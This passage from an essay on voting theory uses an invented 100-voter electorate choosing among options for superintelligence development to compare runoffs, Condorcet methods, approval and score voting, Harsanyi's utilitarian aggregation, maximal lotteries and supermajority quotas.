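Under the two runoff rules, an option can lose because more voters support it. Suppose six of the 36 Build supporters change their minds and move Never from last place to first. Never now has 39 first choices, Conditional 31 and Build 30. Build drops out instead of Conditional, Build's 30 ballots go to Conditional, and Conditional beats Never by 61 to 39. Never would have won without the six extra supporters. Schulze proves that under his method, moving an option up on some ballots cannot make it lose.

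Minimax shares that protection but is vulnerable to clones. Suppose the ballot lists four versions of Build, led by the United States, China, Europe and a joint agency. Voters rank the four versions next to one another, but each group of voters splits as evenly as possible among the four rotations of one order. Every version then loses to another by about 75 to 25. Never's worst defeat still has only 67 votes against it, so Never wins, although nobody has changed their view of Build against Never. Ranked pairs and Schulze would still elect a version of Build. Schulze presents his method as a slight modification of minimax that removes this fault, and he cites random simulations in which the two methods agreed almost 99% of the time.

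Voters may also leave options blank, and Schulze's method treats blanks as tied for last place. The drafters then have to specify whether to measure a majority by the votes on the winning side or by the margin between the sides. The two measures always rank majorities in the same order when every voter ranks every option. But if five of the 36 voters who prefer Build to Never list only Build, Conditional's majority over Never shrinks from 67–33 to 62–33, while Never's majority over Build stays at 64–36. Never's majority is then larger by winning votes (64 to 62), but Conditional's is larger by margin (29 to 28).

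- By winning votes, Conditional's majority over Never is the weaker (62 against 64), and Never wins.
- By margins, Never's majority over Build is the weaker (28 against 29), and Build wins.

A technical clause that few delegates would read could determine whether the result is a permanent ban or no ban. It could also give five voters their worst outcome because they left the rest of their ballots blank.

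### When one option beats all the others

The rules differ less if there is no circle. Suppose the 33 voters who want a permanent ban instead rank the options Never, Conditional, Delay, Build. Conditional then beats Build by 64 to 36, Never by 67 to 33 and Delay unanimously. This makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Borda also elects Conditional here, with 231 points to at most 131 for any other option.

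Plurality and the runoffs start by counting first choices, which haven't changed. Both runoffs still eliminate Conditional and elect Never. Plurality still elects Build, even though Build now loses head to head against every other option. If four of Build's supporters moved Conditional to first place and kept their other options in the same order, all seven rules would elect Conditional.

Borda doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner either. If 60 voters ranked Build, Conditional, Delay, Never and the other 40 ranked Conditional, Delay, Never, Build, a clear majority would put Build first, but Conditional would win the Borda count by 240 points to 180. Defenders of Borda can call this a strength, because 40 voters put Build last and nobody puts Conditional below second. In the earlier example, however, removing Delay changed the Borda winner from Conditional to Build.

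Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze give different results only when there is no Condorcet winner, and the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government reports that virtually all real-world elections have one. If that held for a vote on superintelligence, the choice among these three rules would matter much less than the choice between any of them and a runoff. By Schulze's own count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members combined use his method, including the software project Debian, several Pirate Parties and the Wikimedia Foundation. The Spanish town of Silla, with about 20,000 inhabitants, adopted it for referendums in 2016. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but none of these groups has had to enforce a result against states that rejected it.

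### Approval voting

In approval voting, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. This takes the vote outside the setting of Arrow's theorem, because a ballot shows where a voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which a ranking does not. The same 100 rankings then allow many different results:

| Where voters draw the line | Build | Conditional | Delay | Never | Winner |
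|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below their favourite | 36 | 31 | 0 | 33 | Build |
| Below their second choice | 69 | 67 | 31 | 33 | Build |
| Above their last choice | 69 | 100 | 67 | 64 | Conditional |
| Their favourite, plus anything better than today's policy | 36 | 31 | 31 | 64 | Never |

Small differences in the ballot instructions could produce the last two rows. "Mark every option you could live with" might lead people to reject only their worst outcome. "Mark every option that would improve on the present" would lead them to compare each option with Build, so the 31 Conditional supporters would approve a permanent ban. Delay can't win outright in any row, because anyone who approves it also approves Conditional.

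Approval ballots can protect minorities as well as find popular options. Dong and colleagues propose the "disapproval veto core", in which a group of voters can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer a large enough fraction of the full list of options to it. That fraction must exceed one minus the group's share of the electorate, so a larger group needs a smaller fraction.

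Suppose each of the three groups disapproves of its last choice. The 31 prefer three of the four options (75%) to Build. They need more than 69% to block it, so they can. The 36 can block Never in the same way, and the 33 can block Delay. Nobody can block Conditional. The 33 prefer two options (50%) to it, but they would need more than 67%. Build is the only option (25%) that the 69 who prefer it to Conditional all rank above Conditional, and they would need more than 31%.

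Conditional is thus the only option that survives, although 69 voters prefer Build to it. People who think a decision this serious should not impose anyone's worst outcome may find this result more convincing than Build's win under ranked pairs. But a group's veto power depends on which options are on the ballot. If the ballot had four versions of Build, the 33 voters would prefer five of the seven options (71%) to Conditional, and they could block Conditional if they disapproved of it.

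### Score voting and extreme values

In score voting, each voter gives every option a number, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose all 100 voters give their favourite a 10 and their last choice a 0. The scores they give the options in between can change the winner without changing anyone's ranking. In each row below, the Build group gives Delay a 1, the Conditional group gives Delay a 9 and the Never group gives Conditional a 1.

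| Build group's score for Conditional | Conditional group's score for Never | Never group's score for Build | Total for Build | Total for Conditional | Total for Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 492 | **631** | 485 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | **624** | 415 | 392 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 426 | 415 | **578** |

Delay gets 315 points each time. As with grades, these totals are hard to defend unless voters mean roughly the same thing by an 8.

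Voters could give the scores a common meaning by counting expected deaths. Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day comes to roughly 620 million over a ten-year wait. A 10% risk of killing everyone alive, about eight billion people, comes to 800 million. A voter who counts only people now alive might see the two losses as similar in size, even though superintelligence would prevent only some of the deaths during a wait. For a voter who also counts ten trillion people who might live in the future, a 10% risk of extinction means a trillion expected deaths, about 1,600 times as many as during the wait.

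On a scale from 0 to 10, that second voter has almost no room left to show other differences. If Build gets 0, the ten-year wait lowers Delay's score by less than a hundredth of a point, so Delay gets about 10. Never also gets close to 10 if the voter thinks life without superintelligence would still be well worth living. Suppose all 31 Conditional supporters reason this way and, after rounding, give 10 to Conditional, Delay and Never, and 0 to Build. In the first row of the table, Never rises from 485 to 640 and overtakes Conditional, which stays at 631. The 31 get their third choice by scoring honestly, because their fear of extinction keeps their scores from separating the other three options. They could prevent this only by exaggerating the difference between Conditional and Never.

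Removing the limit would let them express both differences, but a single huge number, for or against Build, could then outweigh everyone else's scores.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper argument for adding in 1955. He started with choices between gambles, which can give a number a meaning. If someone is indifferent between getting Conditional for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of Build and a 30% chance of Never, then Conditional lies 70% of the way from Never to Build in that person's "utility". Harsanyi assumed three things:

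- Each person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility.
- The group also chooses between gambles by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. By the third assumption, a gamble's value to the group can depend only on how much utility it gives each person. A coin toss between two policies gives each person the average of their utilities from those policies, and by the second assumption it must also give the group the average of the group's utilities from them. The same holds for every other mixture of policies, and the only formula that meets this condition for all of them is a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the group must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, no one's weight can be negative.

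Adding utilities can't produce a circle, and it lets a strong preference count for more than a mild one. But the proof doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Suppose Ines has a utility of 1 for Build and 0 for Never, and Ruth has the reverse. With equal weights, the two options tie. Multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by 1,000 would make the sum favour Never, but it would describe the same choices between gambles, so her choices can't show which scale is right. The weights therefore have to come from comparing Ruth's loss with Ines's, and many economists have doubted that anyone can do this scientifically.

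Harsanyi's answer was to imagine an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. This observer would choose the policy with the highest average utility. People do make rough comparisons between harms to different people, for example when hospital staff decide which patient to treat first. But the observer would still have to judge whether it is worse to be Ines, dying of a disease that superintelligence might have cured, or Ruth, killed by a system she voted against.

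Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair group need not follow expected utility. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine and have equal claims, a coin toss seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. Under Harsanyi's second assumption, the coin toss is no better.

The sum is even harder to defend when people disagree about the odds. Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, whereas Max Tegmark and Dean Ball disagree enormously about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if people differ enough in both their probabilities and their values, a group can at best meet conditions like Harsanyi's by adopting one person's view. A group could try to avoid this by asking experts for the probabilities and the public for the values, but it would then sometimes have to reject a policy that everyone preferred.

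### Settling the question by lot

A group can also settle a circle by chance, with odds based on the majorities. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that no single option, or other lottery over the options, would beat the lottery on average in pairwise votes. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets 100%. In a circle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

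Among the 100 voters, Build leads Conditional by 38 votes, Conditional leads Never by 34, and Never leads Build by 28. The lottery therefore gives Build 34%, Conditional 28%, Never 38% and Delay nothing. These odds can be checked by comparing the lottery with each of the first three options. Against Build, the lottery draws Never, which leads Build by 28 votes, 38% of the time, and Conditional, which trails Build by 38 votes, 28% of the time, so the two cancel out. The same happens against Conditional and Never.

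The method is attractive because it doesn't depend on the order of the votes, is independent of clones, and doesn't treat one option in a circle as having a clear mandate. Drawing lots is also a familiar way to share a burden fairly, as with jury service or conscription.

A random draw would be much harder to accept here. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would face a 34% chance of that from a draw that nobody could repeat. Supporters of Build could object just as strongly to a 38% chance of a permanent ban that would deny them a cure. Whatever option was drawn, at least 64 voters would prefer the same alternative to it, and they could cite that majority as a reason to draw again. If the draw were repeated each year until it produced Build, with the same odds each time, the chance of getting Build within five years would be about 87%. States would also need to trust whoever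 ran the draw.

### How large a majority rules out circles

A group can avoid circles without chance if it lets one option defeat another only with a supermajority. The required size depends on the number of options, through a figure named after the Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. If *n* voters have one vote each and a proposal needs *q* of them, Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the formula:

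Nakamura number = *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up

Nakamura's theorem of 1979, as *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states it, says that some option is always undefeated exactly when the number of options is finite and below this number. For 100 voters, the formula gives:

| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Most options with no risk of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
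| 76 | 5 | 4 |
| 81 | 6 | 5 |

With four options, a quota must be above three-quarters to rule out a circle of majorities. Suppose there are 100 voters and the quota is 76. Each majority in a circle of four would leave out at most 24 voters, so all four would leave out at most 96. At least four voters would then belong to every majority, and their own preferences would have to go in a circle, which is impossible in a ranking. With a quota of 75, the four majorities need not have any voter in common. If 25 voters held each of the four rotations of Build, Conditional, Delay, Never, every option would lose to another by exactly 75 to 25.

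A quota of 76 removes the circle among the 100 voters mostly by leaving the choice undecided. Only the unanimous majority for Conditional over Delay meets the quota. Build, Conditional and Never are all undefeated, so the outcome is whichever of them is already in force. Today that would be Build, a policy nobody in particular set, although 64 voters prefer Never. If a treaty had already imposed a permanent ban, the outcome would be Never, although 67 voters prefer Conditional.

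### The case for 64%

The majority needed to rule out circles rises towards unanimity as the number of options grows. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that if people's preferences are unrestricted, circles are possible under every rule short of unanimity. They show that a 64% majority is enough to rule out all circles if voters are sufficiently alike, which requires one restriction on individual preferences and another on how opinion is spread across the population.

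In the simplest case, voters again judge each policy by its distance from their ideal point on a map. The ideal points must also be spread fairly smoothly over a region without gaps or dents, so that opinion doesn't form separate clusters. A later paper, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), widens these conditions and shows that no other policy can then beat the average voter's favourite under a 64% rule.

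To see where such a limit comes from, suppose the voters' ideal points cover a triangle evenly and the current policy is at its centre of gravity. A challenger wins the voters who are closer to it than to the current policy. These voters all lie on one side of a straight line that doesn't reach the centre. The line through the centre that divides the triangle most unequally is parallel to one side, and it cuts off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and four-ninths of the area. No challenger can therefore win more than the other five-ninths of the voters, about 56%. As the number of issues increases, the limit for evenly spread opinion rises, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%.

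Without the assumption about the spread of opinion, the guarantee is much weaker. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe a worst case found by Joseph Greenberg in 1979. If three voters sit at the corners of the triangle with nobody in between, then whatever policy is chosen, two of them will prefer another. To guarantee stability in the worst case, a rule needs a two-thirds majority on two issues, three-quarters on three, and *n*/(*n* + 1) on *n*. Crès and Ünver point out that constitutions and company charters rarely require more than 70%.

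They think this is less dangerous than it looks, because ideology ties positions on many issues together. In their model, random events change how issues line up with a few underlying ideologies. When there are many issues, even Greenberg's worst case almost surely has a policy that no simple majority would replace. It isn't clear that opinions on superintelligence are tied together this way. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so the usual left–right divide explains little of the disagreement, though another divide may yet form.

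The 100 invented voters are close to Greenberg's case. They form three blocs with nobody in between, and all three majorities in their circle (69, 67 and 64) would pass a 64% rule. If real opinion were spread more evenly, the rule could work well, but a campaign that pushed people towards a permanent ban or open development could stop it from working.

### The rules against four kinds of stability

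When the majorities form a circle, no rule can choose an option that satisfies all of them. The fairest test of the first kind of stability is therefore whether a rule elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. The table also covers the order of votes, the effect of other options, and misreporting, which includes moving the approval cutoff in approval voting or exaggerating a score in score voting.

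| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Order of votes can't matter | Other options can't matter | Misreporting can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two-round runoff | No | Yes | No | No |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No, but clones can't change the result | No |
| Borda | No | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs and Schulze | Yes | Yes | No, but clones can't change the result | No |
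| Approval and score | No | Yes | Only if voters keep the same line or scores | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | No, but clones can't change the result | No |
| One ballot drawn at random | No | Yes | Yes, once the ballot is drawn | Yes |
| Quota of 76, otherwise the status quo | No | No, if several proposals could pass | No | No |
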